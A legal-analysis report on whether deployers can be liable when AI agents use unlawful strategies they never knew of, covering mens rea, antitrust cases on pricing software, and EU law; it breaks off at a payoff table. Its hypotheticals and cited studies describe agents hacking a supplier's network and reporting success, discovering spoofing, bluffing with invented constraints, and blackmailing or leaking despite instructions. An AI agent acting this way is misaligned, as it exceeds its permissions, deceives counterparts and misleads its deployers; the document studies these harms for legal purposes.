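# Liability Without Knowledge: Deployers and AI Agents Whose Strategies They Never Understood

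## What the law means by knowing, and three example deployers

A deployer is a person or firm that uses an AI system for its own purposes, whether or not it built the system. Many of the systems that firms now deploy are AI agents, which choose their own series of actions to reach a goal the deployer sets. Sometimes those actions would be unlawful if a person had chosen them. This can make it hard to hold the deployer liable, because much of liability law depends on what the defendant knew or intended, and the deployer may have known only the goal.

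Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes how such a system works. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, breaks a large task into smaller ones, keeps information in external storage, and uses outside software such as search engines and company databases to carry out each step. With a user's credentials, it can complete a financial transaction by itself. Kolt traces much of the danger to the goal the deployer sets, which can easily leave out something the deployer cares about. A capable agent may then sacrifice that thing to do well on the rest.

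People also cannot always work out what the agent did and why. Gervais and Nay (2026) observe in *The Phantom Agent* that these systems form intermediate plans nobody specified, and that their decision processes are opaque even to their designers. In this report, opacity means that the people responsible for a system do not know what strategy it follows or why, either because they could not find out or because they never looked.

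In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and can bind the principal by doing so, as a purchasing manager does when signing an order for a company. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US common law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt points out that the passage begins with the words "at present", and that some scholars would already treat a sufficiently autonomous program as a legal agent, though the apparent consensus is against them. If the program is only an instrument, a court that needs to establish a state of mind has to look to the people who deployed it.

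### From purpose down to strict liability

Lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires its *mens rea*. The usual American reference point is the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many state legislatures have drawn on. It ranks four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability sits below all four because it requires no fault.

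| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious object is to do the act or cause the result | A factory owner pours solvent into a river in order to kill the fish in a rival's fishery |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of the nature of the act, or practically certain of its result | The owner pours the solvent out to save money, practically certain that the fish will die |
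| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The owner knows that the storage tank leaks in hard frosts and fills it in January anyway |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | The owner never inspects the tank and misses a crack that any competent owner would have found |
| Strict liability | The harm occurred, whatever the person knew and however careful the person was | The tank was sound and well maintained, it splits all the same, and the owner pays for the fish |

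Recklessness and negligence concern the same kind of risk, and under the Code both require a gross deviation from proper conduct, but only the reckless owner was aware of the risk. Civil negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care. Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a rule that requires a less culpable one. Where a criminal provision does not specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. It allows strict liability only for minor violations and under statutes in which the legislature plainly meant to impose it.

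Courts cannot observe a state of mind, so they infer it from conduct and circumstances, and earlier warnings often matter most. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability, describes two prosecutions in which they did. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and accepted the danger to save money. The jury acquitted. In California, Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had got out of control or threatened people and other animals about thirty times before they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and on appeal the state's supreme court held that she could be guilty of that charge only if she was aware that her conduct endangered another person's life. A later case from Tempe, Arizona, may be the closer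 guide for a firm whose machine causes the harm. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian there, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part.

### Actual and constructive knowledge

Knowledge in the table means actual awareness. Some rules accept constructive knowledge instead, which means a court treats a person as knowing what a reasonable person in that position would have found out.

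The outcome of a case can depend on which of the two a statute demands, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020) shows. Christopher Sulyma, a former Intel employee, sued the managers of his retirement plans for investing too heavily in assets such as hedge funds. Federal pensions law gave him six years to sue, but only three from the date on which he had "actual knowledge" of the breach. Intel had sent him notices describing the investments, and he had visited the website that held them many times, but he testified that he did not remember reading them. The justices held unanimously that he had to have become aware of the information and that receiving it was not enough, though defendants could still use circumstantial evidence to prove awareness.

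If a deployer keeps a complete log of its agent's actions but nobody reads it, the deployer may have constructive knowledge of what the agent did. The log alone does not satisfy a rule that requires actual knowledge. However, FindLaw's legal dictionary also gives a looser sense of "actual knowledge", in which it is enough to be aware of information that would make a reasonable person inquire further. The wording of each statute therefore has to be checked.

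### Knowing the conduct, the facts and the law

A law may require that defendants knew what they were doing, knew the facts that made it wrongful, or knew that it was illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rehaif v. United States* (2019) separates these three kinds of knowledge. Hamid Rehaif came to the United States on a student visa and stayed after losing his university place. He later shot two guns at a firing range. Federal law bars people who are in the country unlawfully from possessing guns, and punishes anyone who "knowingly violates" the ban. Rehaif knew he was holding a gun, but the trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove he knew he was in the country unlawfully. Rehaif received an 18-month sentence.

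The Supreme Court reversed. The government had to prove that he knew his status, because possessing a gun can be entirely innocent and his status was the fact that made it a crime. His status was a legal matter, but the justices treated a mistake about it differently from plain ignorance of the law, because the mistake kept him from understanding the significance of what he was doing. They also noted, as an exception, that courts have often required no guilty knowledge for regulatory offences that carry only minor penalties.

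Defendants are rarely excused because they didn't know a statute forbade their conduct. The *Model Penal Code* makes knowledge of illegality irrelevant unless the offence itself requires it, and allows a defence only in narrow cases, such as reasonable reliance on an official statement of the law that later proves wrong. The main exceptions in federal law are offences that use the word "willfully". According to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, "knowingly" usually requires knowledge of the facts that make up the offence, while "willfully" usually requires knowledge that the conduct was unlawful. The *Just Security* guide gives copyright and export controls as fields in which prosecutors may have to prove willfulness.

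### Civil and criminal liability

In a criminal case, the state must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can bring prison, a fine and lasting stigma. In a civil case, a private claimant or public agency usually has to show only that its version is more likely than not. The court can then order compensation, a civil penalty or a change in the defendant's conduct. Civil statutes also tend to require a less culpable state of mind, so the Mondaq article predicts that enforcers will turn to them when an AI agent misbehaves. Some of these statutes let courts double or triple the damages. A company cannot go to prison, so the difference between criminal and civil sanctions is smaller for the company than for its managers.

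Many civil rules apply regardless of anyone's state of mind. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, writing on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024), contrast rules that depend on intention with objective standards, such as reasonable care and strict liability, which a court can apply without finding intent. But some civil claims require proof of a mental state. A public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", and private claims for securities fraud require scienter, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud.

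### A hotel, a trading firm and a company with a task to finish

A hotel tells a pricing agent to maximise revenue and gives it a feed of nearby hotels' published rates. The nearby hotels use agents too. After some weeks, all the hotels charge well above the competitive price, although no manager has spoken to another. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which prices stay high because rivals adapt to one another without an agreement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes research on "autonomous algorithmic collusion", meaning high prices that algorithms reach without any human planning to collude.

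Experimental evidence supports the hotel example. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which two sellers offer identical goods and the one with the lower price makes every sale. Conventional learning algorithms ended near the competitive price in 25 of 28 pairings. Language-model agents did not reliably do so. Agents that saw the raw history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period could hold prices above the competitive level when they played one another. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only periodically issued a spread of possible prices, moved towards competitive pricing. The second kind of agent is also cheaper to run, so a hotel might choose between them on cost without considering the effect on its guests.

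The second deployer is a trading firm that tells its agent to maximise returns. The agent starts placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Other traders react to the apparent demand, the price moves, and the agent profits from a real trade on the other side. This is spoofing, which US law has expressly prohibited since 2010. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews simulations in which a trading agent whose only goal was profit discovered spoofing when it could place and cancel orders.

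Agents can find other forms of manipulation. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent in a simulated market without giving it any model of how prices moved. In that market, a trade's lasting effect on the price grew with its size raised to the power of 0.1, so a trade ten times as large moved the price only about 1.26 times as far. Ten small purchases therefore pushed the price up much more than one sale of the same total size pushed it down. A trader who bought slowly and sold quickly could finish with no holdings and a profit, if trading costs were low enough. The agent learned to do this from limited data when volatility was moderate, but failed when prices were very volatile.

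In the third example, a company asks an agent to reconcile its accounts with those of a supplier. A file is missing, so the agent finds a weakness in the supplier's network, breaks in, copies the file and reports that the task is complete. Kolt cites several studies in which AI agents hacked websites autonomously. The researchers had told the agents to hack, so the studies show that agents can do it but not how often they would do it unasked.

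All three deployers set a lawful goal and did not know the strategy, but they were ignorant of different things. The hotel knew its own prices, which it could read every morning, but did not know that they depended on mutual adaptation with its rivals. The trading firm could see orders and cancellations, both of which are routine in lawful trading. Spoofing is wrongful because the trader intends, when placing an order, to cancel it, and no human at the firm had that intent. The company did not know about the conduct itself, since nobody there knew that the agent had entered another firm's computers.

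### Five grades of ignorance

Deployers who truthfully say they did not know may still deserve very different treatment. One may have known of the risk without knowing what specific harm would follow. Suppose the company's engineers saw the agent get around access controls in testing, and the company deployed it anyway. It did not know the agent would enter this supplier's network, just as Knoller did not know which neighbour her dogs would attack. Even so, if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, the company was reckless.

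The trading firm might have discovered in an afternoon of reviewing its order records that its agent cancels nearly every large order within a second. If a reasonable firm would have checked, the failure to do so supports a finding of negligence, and of constructive knowledge where the rule accepts it.

The hotel could have found out only at great expense. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit has to cover the details of deployment as well as the prompt and the underlying model, so reading the agent's instructions would not have been enough. The result also depends on the rivals' agents, which the hotel cannot inspect. The researchers judged it infeasible to test every combination of set-ups, even in simulation. Whether the hotel was negligent depends on how much a reasonable business would spend to avoid that kind of harm, and courts could well disagree about the amount.

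Some deployers could not have found out that their agent was dangerous, because a model may respond differently to the same input and may behave in ways that surprise its own developers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes a law modelled on the Animals Act 1971, an English statute that makes the keeper of a dangerous species strictly liable for the harm it does. The paper acknowledges that the analogy is weak if misbehaviour is random and sporadic, because the user of an agent that has never done anything dangerous cannot know that it is dangerous. A test that depends on known danger would not hold that user liable. Only strict liability that does not require knowledge of the danger would cover such a deployer. Once the first incident comes to light, anyone who keeps the same agent on the same task knows the risk.

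In the last example, the trading firm's compliance officer suspects spoofing and cancels the review that would confirm it. The records are as easy to read as they were for the firm that never thought to read them, but this firm deliberately avoided confirming its suspicion. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and courts often treat it as knowledge.

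## The argument that an opaque AI leaves no one liable

A compliance officer who cancels a review at least has a suspicion to avoid. If nobody at the deployer suspected anything, its lawyers can offer a short argument:

1. Liability requires that the defendant had a certain state of mind about the conduct, such as knowledge or intent.
2. The AI agent's own information and aims do not count as the deployer's.
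3. No person at the deployer had that state of mind.

So no one is liable.

The Law Commission of England and Wales (2025), in *AI and the Law*, worked through a case that fits this argument. A company hands all its communications with investors to an autonomous AI system. The system learns that investors sign more readily when it makes false statements about the company's products, so it makes them, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. English law makes it an offence to induce someone to enter certain investment agreements by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement. The system cannot commit the offence because it is not a legal person. The company probably did not know of any particular false statement. It was reckless only if it was aware that the system might send false statements and took that risk unreasonably, which would be hard to prove if the risk had looked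 very small. The Commission calls the possible result a "liability gap". It does not predict where such gaps will appear, and it notes that the law already leaves some harms caused by people without a remedy.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* extends the argument beyond the deployer. If an agent decides on a crime by itself, its developer did not foresee the crime either, and any people the agent recruits may not know they are helping to commit one. Scholars call this a responsibility gap, a term Gervais and Nay trace to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias.

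A company has no mind of its own, so its state of mind has to come from something else. Premises 2 and 3 rule out the two obvious sources, the machine and the staff. The argument fails if any premise is false. Premise 1 is false for any rule that imposes strict liability or requires only reasonable care. Premise 2 depends on attribution, the rules by which the acts or knowledge of one person or system count as those of another. Premise 3 depends on the evidence in each case, and may fail if even one engineer saw a warning in testing. Opacity matters most to premise 3, because people cannot know a strategy they cannot make out.

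### Why Bathaee expected the legal tests to fail

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) gave the fullest early statement of the problem. It begins by explaining why people cannot read a machine-learning system as they would an ordinary program. The system works out its rules from data instead of following rules that someone wrote, and the result may be unreadable because of its complexity or because of what Bathaee calls dimensionality.

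Complexity makes deep neural networks opaque. They consist of many thousands of simple connected units, and no single unit holds a distinct part of the decision. Bathaee compares the network's knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which a rider cannot pass on as a list of instructions. Dimensionality can make even a simpler system opaque. A program that sorts people into men and women by height and weight can do so by drawing a line across a graph, and anyone can look at the line. With three measurements the line becomes a plane, and with a thousand nobody can picture the boundary.

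Bathaee also distinguishes weak black boxes from strong ones. Investigators can probe a weak black box and roughly rank the information it relies on, but they cannot do even that with a strong one, before or after the event. Bathaee admits that both categories are idealisations.

The article then describes a hypothetical trading system with access to share prices, news feeds and a Twitter account, whose only instruction is to make a profit. It learns to place and withdraw orders rapidly, and to retweet news around the time of its trades. A share price crashes, the system profits, and investors sue over phantom orders and false retweets. The designer can truthfully say that nobody told the system to do either. In *United States v. Coscia*, an earlier spoofing prosecution, the programmer testified that the trader had asked for software that would act "like a decoy", but there would be no such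 instruction if a system had learned the tactic from data.

Laws use intent in different ways, and Bathaee expects opaque AI to cause problems for all of them. Market-manipulation law may require proof that the defendant intended an unlawful effect on prices, which the designer did not. Other laws depend on the defendant's reasons. For instance, US securities law treats a lender's published house valuations as opinions, and a mistaken opinion is generally false only if the speaker did not believe it. A lender that trusted its valuation software would usually not be liable under that claim. Some constitutional discrimination claims require evidence of intent at the outset, so the claimant may lose before any expert has examined the system.

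Bathaee argues that causation raises a similar difficulty, because courts often ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and if the system's creator could not foresee its effects, a reasonable person could not either. Opacity can also hurt claimants who use AI themselves. An investment fund whose system bought shares in a company that lied may be unable to show that the lie influenced the purchase, especially if the fund kept no copy of the system as it was that day.

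The claim about foreseeability is the weakest part of this analysis. The Law Commission explains that negligence does not require the defendant to have been able to foresee the exact mechanism, as long as the harm was a foreseeable risk of the activity. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) also disputes the assumption that unpredictability defeats causation. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of a government-sponsored legal statement on AI harms in England and Wales, told the Law Gazette that in most real examples the cause of harm is someone's decision to use AI, or not to use it. Lavy thought the gap "more theoretical than real", though he acknowledged the question of what happens when harm follows from a reasonable deployment. These replies help a claimant who alleges negligence, but they do much less for one who has to prove an intent to deceive, because deploying AI carelessly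 is not the same as intending to deceive.

### The sliding scale

Bathaee rejects two general remedies, minimum transparency standards and strict liability. Transparency standards could amount to a ban on systems that nobody knows how to make transparent. Strict liability is supposed to encourage firms to take precautions and buy insurance, but Bathaee argues that they can do neither for harms they cannot predict. Both remedies would also favour large companies over new ones. Bathaee proposes instead that the tests for intent and causation should be relaxed as a system becomes more autonomous or less transparent.

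| | Transparent system | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | The ordinary tests apply | Relying on a system without understanding it is evidence of the user's intent and of what harm was foreseeable |
| **Less supervision** | The tests relax, and the user is liable for carelessness in choosing, testing or monitoring the system | Liability is broad, and the user bears the risks that come from the lack of transparency |

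For a black box that runs without supervision, a court would ask only whether deploying it was reasonable. If it was not, the deployer would be liable for harm that it neither intended nor foresaw. In risky settings, such as medical procedures and closely connected markets, the deployer would be liable for the system as an employer is for its staff. Bathaee concedes that this would be equivalent to strict liability. That is hard to reconcile with the case against strict liability, since harms are no easier to predict in a risky setting. A better justification is that even a deployer who can predict nothing can take the precaution of not deploying the system.

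The scale suits the trading firm best, because its agent trades alone by a method that nobody at the firm understands. A court would look for negligence instead of an intent to cancel the orders, and an afternoon spent reading the order records would have revealed the pattern. However, a prohibition aimed at deliberate deceit would then cover carelessness. That may be acceptable in a claim for compensation, but in a prosecution negligence would fall below recklessness, the *Model Penal Code*'s usual minimum. The firm whose compliance officer cancelled the review may need no new rule, because Bathaee thinks existing law could already treat traders as wilfully blind if they suspect spoofing and do not monitor or limit the system.

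For the company whose agent broke into a supplier's network, much depends on how a court describes the deployment. Reconciling accounts sounds harmless, but a court could also describe it as giving an autonomous system open access to the internet. Bathaee asks whether it was reasonable to let the trading system write its own tweets. A court could similarly ask whether the accounts agent needed to be able to reach the supplier's computers, and the company could have answered that without understanding the model. The scale's causation test is less helpful because it would exclude very little. For an unsupervised black box, Bathaee's test is whether the harm was conceivable, and almost any harm is conceivable from an agent that can run software on the internet.

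The scale helps the hotel's guests least. It is unclear which row the hotel belongs in, because a manager who reads the rates every morning is in one sense supervising the agent, but cannot tell from the rates that rivals' agents are adapting to them. The bigger difficulty is that antitrust claims over parallel prices usually require an agreement between the hotels, and guests would still have to prove one if the law relaxed the required state of mind.

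All this is a proposal for reform, and Bathaee accepts that it would require a full-scale revision of many laws.

### How much of the opacity is a choice

Cofone (2026), in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, objects that organisations often choose to be opaque. Some systems are too complex to explain fully. In other cases an expert could understand the system, but the people it affects and their lawyers lack the training. Cofone is most concerned with companies that deliberately withhold information, citing trade secrets or the risk that people will game the system.

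The main example is nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after an illness or injury. Managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the prediction. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the tool went live. According to a lawsuit, fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed, and about nine in ten of the appealed denials were reversed. The company could have learned these facts from its own records without explaining any of the tool's predictions. In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to produce internal documents about the tool, which it had resisted doing for years. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues more generally that companies can justify far less secrecy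 than people assume, because they can disclose different things to different audiences in stages.

UnitedHealth withheld information from patients and regulators but had that information itself. Such secrecy makes premise 3 hard to disprove, but it doesn't make the premise true. A deployer really is ignorant if the vendor withholds the details from it. But it could have asked for error rates and test results before buying, as Cofone recommends, and under some rules failing to ask could give it constructive knowledge of the answers.

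Some opacity would remain whatever was disclosed, as Cofone accepts. The Law Commission quotes the AI developer Anthropic's remark about large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Asking the model to explain itself is unreliable, because the explanation is only another output. Still, a deployer often does not need a full explanation. The trading firm needed to know that its agent cancelled nearly every large order, but not why. The hotel would learn less from outcome data, since high rates might also reflect a busy season.

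### Two experiments on the gap between instruction and conduct

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments in which they could compare an agent's instructions with what it went on to do.

In the first experiment, the researchers told an AI agent to build a working web server with a login system. They left out software packages, denied the agent permission to use certain files, made network ports clash and corrupted configuration files partway through. They varied the order and severity of these failures at random across fifty trials, and logged the agent's actions and stated reasoning. They counted how many approaches it tried and how often it succeeded, and checked whether it ever switched to a different goal.

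It never did. It sometimes gave up, but it then acknowledged the obstacle and did not substitute an easier task. It almost never just repeated a failed command. It finished the job more often when all four kinds of failure occurred at once than when the failures were mild. Gervais and Nay suggest that small repairs had become impossible, so the agent abandoned its original approach, for instance by switching to another programming language. A deployer who blocks one route may therefore push the agent to another that nobody has considered.

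The second experiment set two agents to negotiate a software licence. The buyer's agent was told to minimise cost, keep the terms flexible and obtain the source code. The seller's agent was told to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received a contract template or any advice on tactics. All one hundred sessions ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds, and the contracts contained terms that appeared in neither side's instructions. The agents also bluffed by opening with extreme offers, inventing budget ceilings and claiming cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

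Gervais and Nay state that their controlled tests of selected behaviours do not represent all AI systems or settings and do not show consciousness or moral agency. There are other reasons for caution. Fifty trials of one task cannot show that an agent never changes its goal, because an agent that does so 5% of the time would still have about a one in thirteen chance of not doing so in any of the fifty. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, largely designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments, with little human steering. Nay also has a commercial interest in the subject as the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai. Nay (2026) explains in *The Legal Infrastructure for AI Agents* that the company is building legal infrastructure for an economy run largely by AI agents.

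Neither experiment measured how often an agent would break the law to reach its goal. The obstacles in the first were technical, and the bluffs in the second are familiar from human bargaining. But both experiments show that someone who knows an agent's goal may know little about its methods. The accounts agent that found a file missing faced a similar obstacle to the agent building the server. Expressly forbidding a method may not prevent an agent from using it. The Law Commission describes a developer's test of sixteen advanced models in a simulated business, in which some blackmailed fictional executives or leaked information to competitors even though their instructions forbade it.

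This evidence makes premise 3 more believable in one respect, since a deployer may well not have known that its agent would invent a budget ceiling. But it also makes it harder for deployers to claim ignorance of the general risk, and Gervais and Nay argue that releasing such agents into sensitive fields without safeguards may come to look reckless. Recklessness, however, requires actual awareness of the risk. A published experiment helps show what a reasonable deployer would have known, but a claimant would still need evidence that this deployer had read it or otherwise learned of the risk.

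## Antitrust: what counts as an agreement when software sets prices

Guests who sue a hotel over high room rates must prove that it agreed with its rivals, but not that it was reckless or that anyone there understood its pricing software. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, prohibits every "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts read those words as covering only agreements, and only those that restrain trade unreasonably. Section 1 mentions no state of mind, but firms can hardly agree without knowing something of each other's plans, so what a hotel knew about its rivals matters as evidence of an agreement.

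### Parallel prices, plus factors and the rim

In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained how claimants can prove an agreement. They must show that the firms had a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Claimants rarely have a document or a witness that shows this, so courts let them prove it by inference.

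Claimants usually begin with parallel conduct, such as several hotels raising their rates in the same months. That is not enough, because competitors who face the same costs and customers often act alike without coordinating. Claimants must also show "plus factors", which include a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. The first two factors count for less in a market with few sellers, because sellers who can all watch one another may hesitate to cut prices even without an agreement.

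An agreement among competitors to fix prices is illegal *per se*, so claimants need not prove its effect on the market. Courts judge most other restraints under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

A software vendor does not compete with the hotels it supplies, so its contract with each hotel is not a price-fixing agreement among competitors. Claimants therefore often allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, the hotels are the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels is the rim. If the hotels have no such agreement, there are only separate contracts between the vendor and each hotel.

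The rim, meaning the agreement among competitors, is easy to find when they agree on prices first and then use software to carry out the plan. Bostoen's *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law* notes that writers often cite one such case, in which Amazon sellers fixed the price of celebrity posters. The rim is much harder to find when each firm has dealt only with the software vendor.

### Two lawsuits over the same software

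Cendyn sells software that recommends room rates. Guests have sued Cendyn and its hotel clients in Las Vegas and in Atlantic City, and the appeals courts in the two cases reached different results.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), the claimants had stayed at Las Vegas Strip hotels that adopted Cendyn's software at different times over about a decade. The hotels gave the software their own booking data, and it could also use rivals' published prices. The claimants first alleged that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations. The trial judge dismissed that claim, and they abandoned their appeal on it. They argued instead that the separate licences, taken together, had raised prices.

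The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument in August 2025. The licences for Cendyn's pricing software did not stop any hotel from setting its own rates, and each hotel still had the same incentive to compete for guests. The judges compared the hotels to rivals that hire the same market-research firm. However, they assumed that the hotels had no agreement with one another, and the claimants had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The judges acknowledged in a footnote that the analysis might change if it had. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

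The Atlantic City claimants alleged much more. According to their complaint, each casino-hotel continuously sent Cendyn its unpublished rates and occupancy, and the software used data from all the hotels to produce each one's rates. Staff needed special permission to override a rate, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its staff did so. In 2022 the hotels rented out 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. The complaint also quotes a former Cendyn executive who urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

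The trial judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. The Third Circuit reversed on 29 July 2026. Judges must assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling allows the claim to proceed but does not establish that the hotels conspired.

| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
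|---|---|---|
| **Agreement at issue on appeal** | Each hotel's own licence with Cendyn | An agreement among the hotels, inferred from their conduct |
| **Confidential data** | No allegation that Cendyn pooled it | Cendyn allegedly pooled it and used it to recommend every hotel's rates |
| **What each hotel had to understand** | Knowing that rivals used the same software would not be enough | That its rates drew on all the hotels' data, that the others knew this too, and that they would not undercut it |
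| **Recommendations accepted** | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90%, allegedly |
| **Result** | Claim dismissed | Claim may proceed |

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the Ninth Circuit never considered pooled data or an agreement among the hotels. But the courts do disagree about what it means when a hotel accepts nearly every recommendation. The Ninth Circuit thought a hotel might trust the advice or find it convenient, while the Third Circuit treated a 90% acceptance rate as support for the claim of an agreement.

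The Third Circuit relied heavily on the economics of casinos. A casino-hotel has traditionally sold rooms cheaply to bring in gamblers, so one with falling occupancy should have cut its rates. The hotels did not, and the judges could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. That conclusion seems too strong. According to state figures cited in a footnote to the same opinion, casino takings fell from about 72% of the industry's revenue in 2017 to 55% in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to 19%. Collusion could have produced that shift, but so could each hotel deciding separately to earn more from its rooms.

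Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* describes a test by the economist Joseph Harrington that might help show whether firms have agreed to adopt a vendor's algorithm. If they have, the prices it produces should rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters should on average charge more than firms that do not use it.

The trial judge had also faulted the claimants for not explaining how the software used the data. The Third Circuit replied that they could not be expected to explain Cendyn's proprietary software before obtaining documents about it. The same reasoning limits how far opacity can help a deployer. Suppose the hotel with the revenue-maximising agent had bought it from a vendor that also supplied the neighbours. A manager who had read that the vendor pooled every client's unpublished bookings, and that the neighbours had signed up on the same terms, would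 know the kind of facts that mattered in Atlantic City. It would not help the hotel that nobody there could explain how the model turned those bookings into a rate. The hotel would have a much better defence if the vendor had pooled the data secretly.

Hovenkamp, co-author of an antitrust treatise that both courts cite, thinks the Ninth Circuit was wrong. In his view, a vendor that collects data from competitors and sends back aggregate figures is running an information exchange, which is often lawful. The arrangement becomes price fixing once each client commits to charging the vendor's recommended price, even if the clients never speak to one another. This argument is weakest on the commitment, because the Las Vegas hotels could reject any recommendation and a court would have to infer a promise from how rarely they did.

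### Intent in a criminal case

Price fixing is also a crime, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. The leading case on intent is *United States v. U.S. Gypsum Co.* (1978). Makers of plasterboard had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering to particular customers. The trial judge told the jury that if the calls affected prices, the law presumed that the defendants had intended this. The Supreme Court held instead that intent is an element of a criminal antitrust offence and that the jury has to find it on the evidence. But prosecutors need not prove that the defendant's purpose was to raise prices. If the conduct harmed competition, they need only prove that the defendant knew it probably would.

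For outright price fixing, lower courts have generally required only that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, summarised the department's position in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. On that view, the government must prove that the conduct was intentional but not that the defendant knew it was a crime, so a lawyer's approval is no defence.

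Glad also discussed executives who ask a model to design their pricing rule, or who send an AI agent to coordinate with other conspirators. In the department's view, intent "travels with the human decision" to contribute to the system and rely on it. The person's knowledge and actions matter, regardless of who wrote the code. Glad extended this reasoning to general-purpose language models. By default, many providers train their models on what users type in. If competitors feed confidential prices into the same model, and each knows that its data will shape the advice the others receive, the model could become the hub of a conspiracy.

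Glad said the speech did not preview a charging theory, and it does not bind any court. Glad also gave it two months before the Third Circuit's ruling, and cited the Atlantic City case as one that had failed for lack of a rim. Even so, the speech and the ruling are close in substance. Glad would find a rim where competitors understood that their confidential data would help set one another's prices and took part on that basis.

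This position covers a manager who uses software to do what would be unlawful in person. It does not obviously cover a manager who told an agent to maximise revenue and knew nothing more. The case would be harder if the agent began writing to a competitor. Glad cites Asil and Wollmann (2023), who conclude that criminal liability is probable where an AI tool communicates with a competitor's pricing manager. The human who receives such a message at least knows an offer has been made, but the tool's deployer may not.

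### What a firm has to read: *Eturas*

EU law is broader because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans "concerted practices" between competitors as well as agreements. Either is enough to establish a price-fixing cartel (Brambilla, 2026, *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*). In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered how much a firm must know to take part in a concerted practice that runs through a computer system.

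Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. In 2009 its administrator sent a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on discounts for online bookings, then changed the software to apply it. An agency could still offer a larger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps, much as Cendyn's clients needed permission to override a rate. The Lithuanian competition authority fined Eturas and thirty agencies. Some agencies said they had never read the message.

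The Court held that an agency that knew what the message said could be presumed to have joined in the discount cap unless it distanced itself by objecting to the administrator, reporting the matter to the authorities or consistently giving larger discounts. Proof that Eturas had sent the message did not by itself establish that an agency had read it. National courts could infer awareness from the sending together with other consistent evidence, provided that the agency had a fair chance to rebut the inference. It could do so by showing, for instance, that it had not received the message or had not opened that part of the system.

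In the Intel pension case, the US Supreme Court similarly distinguished receiving information from reading it. Once a firm has read the message, however, *Eturas* is stricter than US law. Carrying on in silence creates a presumption that the firm has to overcome, whereas in the United States it would be just one piece of circumstantial evidence.

If a hotel manager in the EU saw a vendor's notice that rates would no longer fall below a certain floor and kept using the vendor's system, the hotel would face a serious risk of antitrust liability. If only the hotel's AI agent had processed the notice, a court would first have to decide whether to treat the hotel as having read it. With no notice and no shared system, the *Eturas* judgment would not apply, because EU law leaves firms free to adapt independently to what their rivals do.

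### Why tacit collusion is lawful

The hotel in the original example had its own agent and a feed of published rates, but no contact with its neighbours. Harrington's (2019) *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* examines almost exactly this situation. Two managers separately adopt learning software that they do not understand, and neither knows about the other. After a while prices and profits rise, which pleases both managers.

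Harrington defines collusion as keeping prices high through a strategy that rewards rivals for keeping their prices up and punishes them for cutting. This table, adapted from one of Harrington's, shows a hotel's nightly profit when it and a single rival can each charge a low or a high rate.

| | Rival charges low | Rival charges high |
|---|---|---|
| **Hotel charges low** | 2 | 6 |
| **Hotel charges high** | 1 | 4 |

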